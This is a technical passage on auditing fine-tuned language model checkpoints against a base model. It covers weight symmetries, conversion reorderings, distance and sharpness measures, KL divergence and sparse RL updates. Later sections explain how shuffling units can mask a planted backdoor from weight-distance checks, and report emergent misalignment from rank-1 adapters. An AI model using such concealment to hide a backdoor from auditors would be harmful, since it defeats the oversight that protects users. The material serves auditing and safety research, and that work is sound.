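stays constant throughout training, as *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proved. Scaling w up and v down always increases h, so among all the rescaled versions of a unit, only one has a given value of h. Under gradient flow, then, the unit can't slide freely along its rescaling symmetry. The same derivation works for the up row and down column of a unit in a gated MLP.

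Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) show in *Transformative or Conservative?* that gradient flow also conserves two matrices for each attention head, W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ and W_VW_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O, in a transformer without RoPE or normalisation layers. For a head of size 128, each matrix is symmetric and so has 8,256 independent entries, while a change of basis has 16,384 free numbers. Conservation therefore fixes the basis less completely than it fixes the scale of a ReLU unit.

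Real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation slightly. After one step of gradient descent, the terms proportional to η cancel and h has changed by exactly

η²(|g_w|² − |g_v|²).

Marcotte and colleagues prove that under SGD the expected drift is at most proportional to η² times the number of steps, if the gradients stay bounded. They saw the predicted dependence on η² in a small transformer trained to classify film reviews. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, also shrinks h. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, combine the two effects. With weight decay λ, and with time t equal to η times the number of steps,

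h(t) = e^(−2λt) h(0) + η ∫₀ᵗ e^(−2λ(t−s)) (|g_w|² − |g_v|²) ds.

The formula closely matched measurements on VGG-16, an image classifier, over 100 passes through its training data. For example, in a fine-tune of 1,000 steps with η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, t is 0.01, and weight decay (the first term) shrinks h by 0.2%.

When η is so large that the weights begin to oscillate across a valley of the loss (the edge of stability), h can change much more. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, show that in a model whose output is the product of its two weights, the oscillation pushes the weights towards equal size. Once the oscillation stops, h stays at the value it has reached, which usually isn't zero.

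Adam weakens the argument further. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Their numerical search found no conserved quantities for an attention layer, or for a two-layer linear network unless it has a single weight in each layer. An auditor therefore can't expect an Adam fine-tune to keep h exactly, and has to rely on fine-tunes being short. A sudden rewriting would still stand out. Multiplying an up row by 10, for example, increases its squared norm a hundredfold, which ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to do.

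### How coordinates get lost without any bad intent

The simplest case is a suspect model that wasn't derived from the base. Random initialisation makes every ordering of the units equally likely, and since training is equivariant, every ordering of the finished network is equally likely too. Unit 17 of one training run therefore has no special connection with unit 17 of another, even if both runs used the same data. The runs may also learn different functions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Random starts led to six distinct solutions, in two families that compute different functions.

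File conversion is a more misleading case, because the suspect may be an exact copy of the base. Programs differ in where they store the two members of each rotary pair of query or key coordinates. Meta's original Llama code puts them next to each other, while Hugging Face's library puts all the first members before all the second members. The forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk* reproduces the conversion code, which reorders the rows of the query and key matrices and copies everything else unchanged.

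In Llama 7B, each head has 128 query rows. Counting from 0, the converter moves row 2k to position k and row 2k + 1 to position 64 + k, so row 2 goes to position 1 and row 1 goes to position 64. Only rows 0 and 127 stay in place. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know this subtracts Meta's file from the converted one. If the rows of a head have similar lengths and are roughly at right angles to each other, the comparison gives these results.

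| Matrices compared | Distance, as a share of the base's norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key, as stored | about 140% | about 0.02 |
| Query and key, after reordering the base's rows in the same way | 0 | 1 |
| Value, output and MLP | 0 | 1 |

It would look as if someone had retrained the query and key matrices in all 32 layers and left everything else unchanged. The singular values wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The reordering splits each head's 128 rows into 20 closed cycles, so if the query matrix has full rank, the difference has rank 128 − 20 = 108 per head and 3,456 over 32 heads. That looks more like full fine-tuning than like a rank-16 adapter.

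This reordering preserves the output only if the program that runs the model also changes its pairing. Unlike the symmetries of a fixed transformer, it therefore changes both the weights and the code. A bug in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, left the two mismatched. Its converter skipped the reordering for one 4-bit format, and TinyLlama produced gibberish, with a perplexity of 4,419 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). The fix, llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path*, lowered the perplexity to 43.9.

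A converter may also rescale weights. When the Llama 3.1 converter in MaxText (2025), a Google library for training language models, imports a Hugging Face model, it reorders the rotary coordinates and divides the query weights by the square root of the head size, which is about 11.3 for heads of size 128. If an auditor undid only the reordering, the query matrices would still differ from the originals by 91%, even though their cosine similarity would be 1. According to a warning in MaxText's documentation, these steps "are not simple re-mappings".

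Compression tools can cause larger changes. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, and a few unusually large entries can force coarse rounding on all the others. Some methods, including *GaugeQuant*, therefore rotate the weights first to spread out the large entries. If a tool applies a random rotation to a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, every large matrix attached to the stream will have a cosine similarity near 0 with its original. Such a tool has to fold the normalisation gains away first, so gains that all equal exactly 1 hint that a checkpoint may have been rotated. Undoing the rotation doesn't bring ΔW back to zero, because the quantization errors remain.

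Pruning removes parts of a model, and the remaining parts move up to fill the gaps. Zhu and colleagues traced the layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to layers of Llama 3.1-8B, the model Meta pruned to create it. If pruning removes only whole layers, the remaining matrices keep their shapes, so subtracting the base's weights from the suspect's raises no error, even though layer 12 of the suspect may descend from a different layer of the base.

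Merging usually disrupts the coordinates less than the other cases do. Averaging two fine-tunes of the same base gives the base plus half of each weight difference, so the merged model keeps the base's coordinates. However, the auditor then sees a single ΔW that combines the changes from both fine-tunes.

### An adapter or a merged checkpoint

How much this matters to an auditor depends on what the supplier delivers. If it is a LoRA adapter, the auditor can add it to a trusted copy of the base. The factors B and A are still ambiguous, but their product isn't, and it has to be in the base's coordinates because an adapter made for a rotated or shuffled base would generally damage the model when added to the original.

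A low-rank adapter can still reorder a few hidden units. Swapping two of them changes each of the gate, up and down matrices by a matrix of rank 1, so a rank-16 adapter on all three could swap 16 separate pairs without changing the function the model computes. Nothing in ordinary training favors such swaps, and a rank-16 adapter can't reproduce a rewriting as extensive as the Llama conversion.

ΔW can be precise even if the training data didn't fully determine it. Singh also trained pairs of adapters that started from the same function but with rotated factors. Under Adam, the products BA of a pair trained on text ended 0.28 apart, while their losses on new text differed by only 0.0008 nats.

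If the supplier instead merges the adapter and delivers W + BA as a full checkpoint, the file may no longer use the base's coordinates. Someone could have converted, rotated, rescaled or shuffled the weights after training, so the auditor has to consider all the symmetries again. Merging also loses information. In bfloat16, any entry of BA smaller than about 0.2% of the matching entry of W is lost to rounding, and the other entries are rounded too, so the difference from the base no longer has rank 16. If the supplier can also provide the adapter, the auditor can merge it into the trusted base and check that the result matches the delivered checkpoint up to rounding.

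## Measuring the distance between two sets of weights

After subtracting the base weights from the suspect weights to get ΔW, an auditor still has to reduce billions of small differences to a statement such as "this fine-tune changed little". The usual measures are the Frobenius norm of ΔW, that norm as a percentage of the base's norm, and the cosine similarity between the base and suspect matrices. Auditors also commonly report the share of parameters changed, which is the fraction of entries that differ between the two files, and the rank of ΔW, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-16 adapter gives a ΔW of rank at most 16. Full fine-tuning usually gives a ΔW of full rank, because a tiny singular value counts as much as a large one, so auditors may count only the singular values above some cutoff.

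All five measures can be badly misleading if someone rewrites one model and not the other. The table gives their values for one up matrix of Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has 14,336 rows (one per hidden unit) and 4,096 columns. The values depend on the assumptions that the rows have equal lengths and are roughly at right angles to one another, and that the other matrices change to keep the output the same.

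| Rewriting of the suspect | Norm of ΔW, relative to base | Cosine similarity | Share changed | Rank of ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the hidden units | about 141% | about 0 | nearly 100% | 4,096 |
| Double every up row | 100% | 1 | 100% | 4,096 |
| Flip the sign of every up row | 200% | −1 | 100% | 4,096 |
| Multiply one up row by 128 | 106% | 0.69 | 0.007% | 1 |
| Rotate the residual stream at random | about 141% | about 0 | nearly 100% | 4,096 |

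The measures can also contradict each other. Multiplying a single row by 128 is a tiny edit judged by the share of weights changed or the rank of the difference, but a huge one judged by the norm of the difference, even though the model computes the same function as before.

The measures are more reliable if both models were rewritten in the same way, for example because the same program converted both files. A shared reordering turns ΔW into PΔW, which has the same entries in a different order, so all five measures stay the same. A shared rotation preserves the norms, the cosine similarity and the rank, but it spreads a change in one entry over a whole row or column, so the share of parameters changed can rise from almost none to almost all. A shared rescaling of the units preserves that share and the rank but changes the other three measures. A shared change of basis by an arbitrary invertible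 matrix preserves only the rank.

In the two-unit network, rescaling unit A by a factor of 10 moved the weights (1, 2, 3, −1, 1, −1) by almost five times their norm without changing the function. A factor of 1,000 would move them by 542 times their norm. The distance between two sets of weights therefore means little unless we know how quickly the function changes over that distance.

### Sharp and flat minima

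Researchers who study generalisation (how well a network does on data outside its training set) ran into the same problem. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights move a little in any direction, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. The conjecture that networks at flat minima generalise better goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling undermines most definitions of flatness. Take a network with a single hidden unit, θ₂·ReLU(θ₁x), and train it to output 1 at x = 1. For positive θ₁, the squared-error loss is

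L = ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)².

Every pair with θ₁θ₂ = 1 is a minimum of the loss, and all these pairs compute the same function. At a minimum, the curvature of the loss is θ₂² along θ₁ and θ₁² along θ₂. At (1, 1), both curvatures are 1. At (10, 0.1), they are 0.01 and 100, so this minimum is much sharper even though the function is the same.

For a whole hidden layer of ReLU units, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α turns the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives) into DHD, where D multiplies the first layer's coordinates by 1/α and the second layer's by α. Dinh and colleagues use this to prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent one with arbitrarily large curvature. Another definition of sharpness, the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimum, also fails under rescaling. Shrinking the first layer until its norm equals ε, and enlarging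 the second to compensate, brings a first layer of zeros within distance ε of the minimum. With that layer, the network gives the same output for every input, so the measured sharpness is at least the loss of a network with constant output.

Dinh and colleagues accepted that the minima ordinary training finds tend to be flatter when they generalise well. They objected to using flatness to explain generalisation without specifying how the network is parametrised. Similarly, the size of ΔW can be informative for fine-tunes that ordinary training produced from the same base, but not if a supplier may have rescaled the weights.

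One response was to measure each movement relative to the weight it changes. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, call the result adaptive sharpness. In the one-unit example, a 10% step in each weight takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). The product is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss rises by the same amount. Kwon and colleagues compared networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. The rank correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap (the loss on new data minus the training loss) was 0.17 with ordinary sharpness and 0.64 with adaptive sharpness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses two other measures that rescaling layers doesn't affect, the Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness.

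Despite its earlier success, adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation when *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions of it, mostly on transformers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) suspected that this was because adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling but not for changes of basis in attention heads. They defined sharpness on a quotient space, in which all weight settings related by a symmetry count as one point. This strengthened the rank correlation with the generalisation gap from −0.41 to −0.71 across 72 image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, and from 0.06 to 0.38 across 35 fine-tunes of the language model BERT.

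Sharper minima went with better generalisation in the image classifiers but worse generalisation in the language models, and da Silva and colleagues don't yet know why. Removing the symmetries made the sharpness measure well defined, but experiments were still needed to find out how it relates to behaviour. An auditor should expect a weight distance corrected for symmetries to need the same kind of testing.

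### The smallest distance over all rewritings

The natural correction is to try every rewriting of the suspect and keep the smallest distance. With θ for the base's weights and θ′ for the suspect's,

d(θ, θ′) = min over g of ‖g·θ′ − θ‖,

where g runs over a chosen group of symmetries. *Perspective* (2017), a paper on the loss landscapes of neural networks, still described a distance of this kind as unexplored. In the two-unit network, with g running over reorderings, the corrected distance between the original and the swapped version is 0. Halving unit B's outgoing weight still gives 0.5, or 12% of the norm, because no reordering brings the two networks closer.

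Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, state when such a minimum is a proper metric. This means that it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only between equivalent objects. The condition is that the transformations form a group of linear isometries, that is, linear maps that preserve distances. Williams and colleagues compare activations, but the argument carries over to weights. Because g preserves distances,

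‖g·θ′ − θ‖ = ‖θ′ − g⁻¹·θ‖,

so it makes no difference which of the two models the auditor rewrites. Reorderings and rotations are isometries, as are sign flips.

For a single reordering or a single rotation, standard algorithms find the exact minimum distance in a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of units or dimensions. If a transformer's residual stream has kept its axes, each MLP's hidden units can be reordered independently of the other MLPs, so these algorithms can match each MLP separately. An auditor can join each unit's gate row, up row and down column into one vector, then pair the two models' vectors to minimize the total squared distance. The search is harder if the residual stream may also have rotated, because the best pairing and the best rotation depend on each other. The layers of ordinary deep networks depend on each other in a similar way, because reordering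 one layer also reorders the columns of the next.

An algorithm that doesn't find the best g gives only an upper bound on the corrected distance. A small result still shows that the models are close, up to symmetry, because the algorithm has found a g that achieves it, but a large result could mean either that the models differ or that the search failed.

### Why rescaling needs a normalisation

Applying the same rescaling to both networks can change the distance between them, so the corrected distance depends on which of its equivalent sets of weights represents the base model. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) consider taking the smallest distance over rescalings of both networks, but say this may be hard to compute.

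Minimising over all rescalings would create a worse problem, because it would give a distance of zero between two networks that compute different functions. The original two-unit network and the version in which unit B's outgoing weight is −0.5 instead of −1 are 0.5 apart. If we multiply B's incoming weights by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weight by 1,000 in both networks, the incoming weights still agree and the outgoing weights become −0.001 and −0.0005, so the distance falls to 0.0005. Larger factors bring it as close to zero as we like, but the outputs at (1, 0) are still −2 and −0.5.

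The remedy is to set every unit's scale by a rule before measuring the distance. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) work up from the first layer of a ReLU network, scaling each hidden unit's incoming weights to length 1 and compensating in the next layer's weights. They then match the two networks' units layer by layer, using cosine similarity. This doesn't guarantee the smallest possible distance, and the distances ignore biases. But if one network is a shuffled copy of the other, the procedure almost surely matches their units perfectly. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) also normalises ReLU units before matching them, then averages the distances between matched units into a score from 0 to 1.

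The rule makes the distance well defined, but the distance depends on which rule is used. With incoming weights scaled to length 1, the edit changes unit B's outgoing weight in the two-unit network from −3.16 to −1.58, and the distance is 38% of the norm. Another reasonable rule scales each unit's incoming and outgoing weights to equal lengths, which gives a distance of 22% for the same edit. Rescaling the network changes neither figure, but a threshold such as "below 25%" is meaningful only if the rule is specified.

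For small differences, an auditor can instead remove the part of ΔW that runs along the symmetry. Rescaling a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v initially moves it in the direction (w, −v). If the unit's weights changed by (Δw, Δv), the part along this direction is

[(Δw·w − Δv·v) / (|w|² + |v|²)] · (w, −v).

Subtracting the part of the weight difference that lies along symmetry directions leaves the part that can affect the function to first order. Dong and Cheng (2026) develop this approach for networks with one hidden layer in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. They measure the remaining part by how much it changes the outputs on a sample of data, so the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights. The method fails where a unit has zero weights or two units have parallel incoming weights,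 because other weight changes can then also leave the function unchanged.

### Comparing products along paths

Rescaling changes single weights but not the product of the weights along a route from an input to an output, because each factor meets its inverse on the way. Gonon and colleagues collect these products into one long vector Φ(θ). The two-unit network has four paths:

- x₁ through A: 1 × 1 = 1
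- x₂ through A: 2 × 1 = 2
- x₁ through B: 3 × (−1) = −3
- x₂ through B: (−1) × (−1) = 1

So Φ = (1, 2, −3, 1). Multiplying A's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves all four numbers the same.

The distance between two such vectors also limits how far the outputs can differ. Gonon and colleagues prove that

‖f(θ, x) − f(θ′, x)‖₁ ≤ max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in the input. Changing B's outgoing weight to −0.5 gives Φ = (1, 2, −1.5, 0.5), at a distance of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. No input with entries between −1 and 1 can therefore change the output by more than 2. The input (1, −1) reaches this limit, since the output there goes from −4 to −2. An ordinary distance can't give a bound this tight for every way of writing the network, because rescaling can make the distance arbitrarily large while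 the outputs stay the same.

The inequality requires that no weight be positive in one network and negative in the other. Pruning, rounding, and small enough training steps meet this condition, but fine-tuning can easily change the sign of weights near zero. An auditor can handle this by adding an intermediate network in which the weights that changed sign are set to zero. The inequality holds from the base to the intermediate network and from there to the suspect, so the sum of the two bounds limits the total difference.

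Φ has far too many entries to write out for a large network. A single pass through the network gives the sum of their absolute values, ‖Φ(θ)‖₁, and subtracting one network's sum from the other's gives a lower bound on the path distance. The bound is exact if no entry of Φ has a larger absolute value in the second network than in the first, as after pruning. In the example, the sums are 7 and 5, which gives the correct distance of 2. For a general fine-tune, Gonon and colleagues also provide an upper bound from normalised weights, but it multiplies the largest difference between those weights by at least the square of the network's width, which is a million at a width of 1,000.

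Reordering the units reorders the paths, so the auditor has to match the units first. Without this step, the swapped two-unit network has a path distance of 10 from the original. More seriously, the theorem covers ReLU networks with features such as skip connections and pooling, but not attention. Someone auditing a language model can still compare products, such as W_OW_V, instead of comparing W_O and W_V separately, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

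### Importance scores based on gradients

An auditor may care more about whether a change falls on important parts of the model than about its size. A common importance score is the size of the loss gradient with respect to a part's weights. Kim tested whether such scores stay the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the model's predictions. Kim multiplied each attention head's query matrix by a factor c and divided its key matrix by c, using different factors for different heads, or did the same with the value and output matrices. After checking that the predictions were unchanged, Kim computed the scores again.

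In 66 comparisons on models trained for GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the two versions of a layer shared a median of only one of their three highest-scoring heads. In 14 tests, Kim also removed the lowest-scoring 15% of heads across whole models. The effect was largest in an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Kim removed 22 heads from each version, and 18 of them were the same in both. One version then classified 94.84% of the reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing.

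The cause is that a gradient shrinks by the factor that its matrix grows by. If the two gradients of a pair have squared norms a and b, rescaling the pair changes the squared score from a + b to

ac² + b/c²,

which has no upper limit. Kim proves that, as long as these gradients are nonzero, suitable factors can put the heads in any order at all.

Several corrections gave the same top three heads in all 66 comparisons. One balances the norms of each pair of matrices before computing gradients, and another multiplies each gradient's norm by the norm of its weights. A third measures how the outputs change when a head is removed, without using parameter gradients. Kim warns that this agreement doesn't make a correction useful, since the heads that balancing selects can still be the wrong ones to remove.

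The inner product of the gradient with the weight difference ΔW estimates the change in loss to first order. Rescaling both models in the same way leaves this estimate unchanged, because the factors in the gradient and in ΔW cancel. The estimate doesn't help if only the suspect model was rescaled, because ΔW then includes the rescaling itself.

### Recognising a rewritten checkpoint

A large distance on the naive measures can be evidence of a rewriting if the two models' outputs match. If a suspect's matrix were unrelated to the base's, its output for the same input vector would typically differ from the base's by about 141%. Replacing the matrices throughout a model with unrelated ones should reduce its text to gibberish. So if an auditor finds a full-rank ΔW of that size, but the two models' logits agree up to rounding on varied text, a rewriting is by far the most likely explanation. A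 separate model trained to imitate the base would also have unrelated weights, but its logits would match only roughly.

| What happened to the suspect | Weight difference | Logits on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | small, cosine similarity near 1 | similar to the base's |
| Extensive rewriting | large, usually full rank | equal up to rounding |
| Fine-tuning and extensive rewriting | large, usually full rank | similar to the base's |
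| Separate training | large, full rank | generally different |

To locate the rewriting, the auditor can copy matrices from the suspect into the base. If someone shuffled an MLP's hidden units, copying only the up matrix damages the base, but copying the gate, up and down matrices together does not. Similarly, in the swapped two-unit network, combining the swapped incoming weights with the original outgoing weights gives 3 − 1 = 2 at the input (1, 0), while using all the swapped weights gives the correct −2.

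The pattern of the difference also helps. Shuffling an MLP's neurons leaves the attention matrices unchanged, while rotating the residual stream affects every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Rescaling rows changes their lengths but keeps their cosine similarities with the base's rows at 1 or −1. Large rescaling factors would also look unusual in attention heads, since balancing the paired matrices in the eight public checkpoints that Kim examined took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077.

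Small rewritings don't leave this signature. Swapping two of the 14,336 hidden units in the Mistral example changes the up matrix by about 1.7% of its norm, well within the range that Wang measured for ordinary instruct models. Comparing the matrices row by row would still reveal the swap, because the two swapped rows would have cosine similarities near 0 and all the others would be near 1.

A rewriting can also hide a real edit. Suppose a supplier plants a backdoor by changing a matrix by 1% of its norm and then shuffles the units. If the edit is unrelated to the shuffle, it raises the total difference only from 141.421% to about 141.425% of the norm. The outputs may also barely change on text without the trigger.

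## When a small weight change is a large change in behaviour

If the auditor undoes the shuffle in that last example, the corrected distance is 1% of the norm, but the backdoor is still there. How much a weight change affects behaviour depends on its direction as well as its size.

### Direction and length

Write δ for the list of all the weight changes. If they are small, then

f(θ + δ, x) ≈ f(θ, x) + J(x)·δ,

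where the Jacobian J(x) holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight at the input x. In the two-unit network at the input (1, 0), J is (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 3), in the same order as the weights. Changing unit B's outgoing weight by 0.5 therefore moves the output by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Changing unit A's second incoming weight by 0.5 is a step of the same length, but it has no effect at (1, 0), because that weight multiplies x₂, which is 0. At (0, 1) it moves the output from 2 to 2.5.

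The contrast is much greater in a large matrix. If ΔW has n columns and random, independent entries, it changes the output for a typical input vector a by about ‖ΔW‖·‖a‖/√n. If ΔW instead has a single pair of singular directions, with its input direction along a, the change is ‖ΔW‖·‖a‖. With 4,096 columns, that is 64 times as much. Such a ΔW would need only about 1/64 of W's norm, or 1.6%, to produce an output as large as W's output for a typical vector. Wang measured differences larger than 1.6% in some ordinary instruct models. This ΔW doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to a.

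Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in trained models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. Larger models tolerated larger random changes to their weights with almost no loss of performance. But performance fell sharply when the weights moved in the worst directions, and adversarial fine-tuning moved them in nearly those directions.

### KL divergence for small changes

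A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The usual way to compare the base's probabilities p with the suspect's probabilities q is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero only if p and q are the same. Since zero is also its lowest possible value, the KL divergence has no first-order term in δ, and for small changes

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

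where F is the Fisher information matrix. If J holds the derivatives of the logits, then F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J. Writing Δz = Jδ for the change in the logits turns the formula into

½ [Σᵢ pᵢ(Δzᵢ)² − (Σᵢ pᵢΔzᵢ)²].

For a small change in the logits, the KL divergence from the base model is approximately half the variance of the logit change under the base's probabilities, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) points out. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. Raising one token's logit by 0.2 gives a KL of about 0.005 if the token had a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.00002 if it had a probability of 0.001.

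Unlike a plain distance, δᵀFδ ignores small steps along a continuous symmetry, because they don't change the logits. Applying the same linear change of basis to both models also leaves its value unchanged. But F has one row and one column for every weight in the model, so researchers often keep only its diagonal. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) notes that this shortcut gives different answers in different bases, even though the underlying problem is the same.

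The formula also fails for large changes. If a token has probability 0.001, adding 7 to its logit raises its probability to 0.52. The formula gives a KL of 0.024, but the exact value is 0.73. An auditor who can run both models should therefore compute the KL from their outputs, which doesn't require F.

Many of a model's choices can change even when the exact KL looks small. A model that always picks the most likely token changes its choice when the gap between the top two logits changes sign. The gap moves in proportion to δ and the KL in proportion to δ², so if the KL is 100 times smaller, the gap still moves a tenth as far. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses this reasoning to predict how often compressed models change their choices. On each collection of text, the median ratio of the measured rate to the predicted rate was between 0.93 and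 1.09. Rounding the weights to 8 bits gave a median KL of 0.0009, and rounding them to 3 bits gave 0.34.

### When most of the weights stay the same

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning usually has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after each kind of training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in a broad sense that includes training on ranked pairs of answers, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15%. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged from its base model.

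In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks, the sparse update matrices had an average rank of more than 99% of the maximum. An auditor would therefore judge these fine-tunes to be small by the share of weights changed, but close to the largest possible by rank.

Rounding explains part of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems with reinforcement learning. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% were unchanged after rounding to bfloat16. At the learning rates common in reinforcement learning, most updates are too small, relative to the weights, to change their bfloat16 values. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their own training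 in the more precise float32 format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

A fixed tolerance such as 0.00001 can miscount unchanged weights because bfloat16 rounding depends on a weight's size. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted with a relative tolerance equivalent to exact equality in bfloat16. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

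Zhu, Zhang and colleagues don't think precision is the whole explanation, since the training software keeps its running totals in float32, where small steps can add up. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same base, with different data and algorithms, also tended to change the same weights. In the query matrix of one layer, 58% of the positions changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. This extra overlap disappeared when they rotated parts of the base without changing its function. So the share of weights that change depends on the number format and the learning rate, and which weights change depends on the coordinates.

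### Reasoning gains from 13 trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix W by

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V come from the largest singular directions of W, and the P matrices are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many matrices can share. Reinforcement learning on 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 numbers raised it to only 83%.

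On a wider set of six maths benchmarks, training 196 numbers raised the model's average score from 40.3 to 53.2, while full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Their results cover only maths, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that a small adapter can reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. In all four pairs of models tested, a rank-32 adapter trained on 100 problems to imitate a model that had gone through reinforcement learning matched that model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks.

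Although the fine-tune trains only thirteen numbers, the shared v changes nearly every entry of every matrix it applies to, apart from changes lost to rounding. The count of trained numbers measures how much information the fine-tune stores, not how far the weights moved.

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, separated the two. They used TinyLoRA to make a robot-control model carry objects higher, with 8 to 384 trained numbers, and then scaled the updates to the same Frobenius norm. At that norm, the effect grew with the number of trained numbers N roughly as N^0.52 when they trained with reinforcement learning and as N^0.23 when they used an evolutionary search. Going from 32 to 384 numbers thus multiplied the effect by about 3.6 or 1.8. Because the updates had equal length, the difference must come from their direction.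 (Tcheng and Zhu trained each version only once, in simulation.)

The length of a weight change still affects behaviour when its direction is fixed, though not always in proportion. One reinforcement-learning update with 256 numbers raised the carrying height by 65 mm but cut the success rate on eight other tasks from 96% to 54%. The same update scaled to 60% of its length raised the height by 32 mm, and success on the other tasks recovered to 93%.

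### Rank-one adapters and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training one such adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another language model score the answers for alignment and coherence. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply.

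Rao and colleagues were more sceptical about other claims. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, but once the good and bad answers were matched in length, training on more bad advice could misalign it again. The good advice had appeared to prevent this at first, when its answers were much longer. Sudden turns in the direction of the adapter's vectors did not reliably coincide with the onset of misalignment, although Turner and colleagues had linked the two.

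A low-rank update can also be large. The software multiplied this rank-1 adapter by 256, so its ΔW could have a large norm even though its stored numbers were small.

Rank-1 adapters can also affect behaviour that the training data didn't cover. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, gave models a message in which the user is about to report the result of a coin flip that decides whether they make a harmless or a harmful request. The ordinary instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B strongly favoured the result that leads to the harmless request. Rank-1 adapters trained on bad sports or financial advice removed about half of this bias, and rank-32 adapters removed far more. The adapters also differed in scale and in the matrices they changed, so Nguyen doesn't treat the comparison as a clean test of rank.

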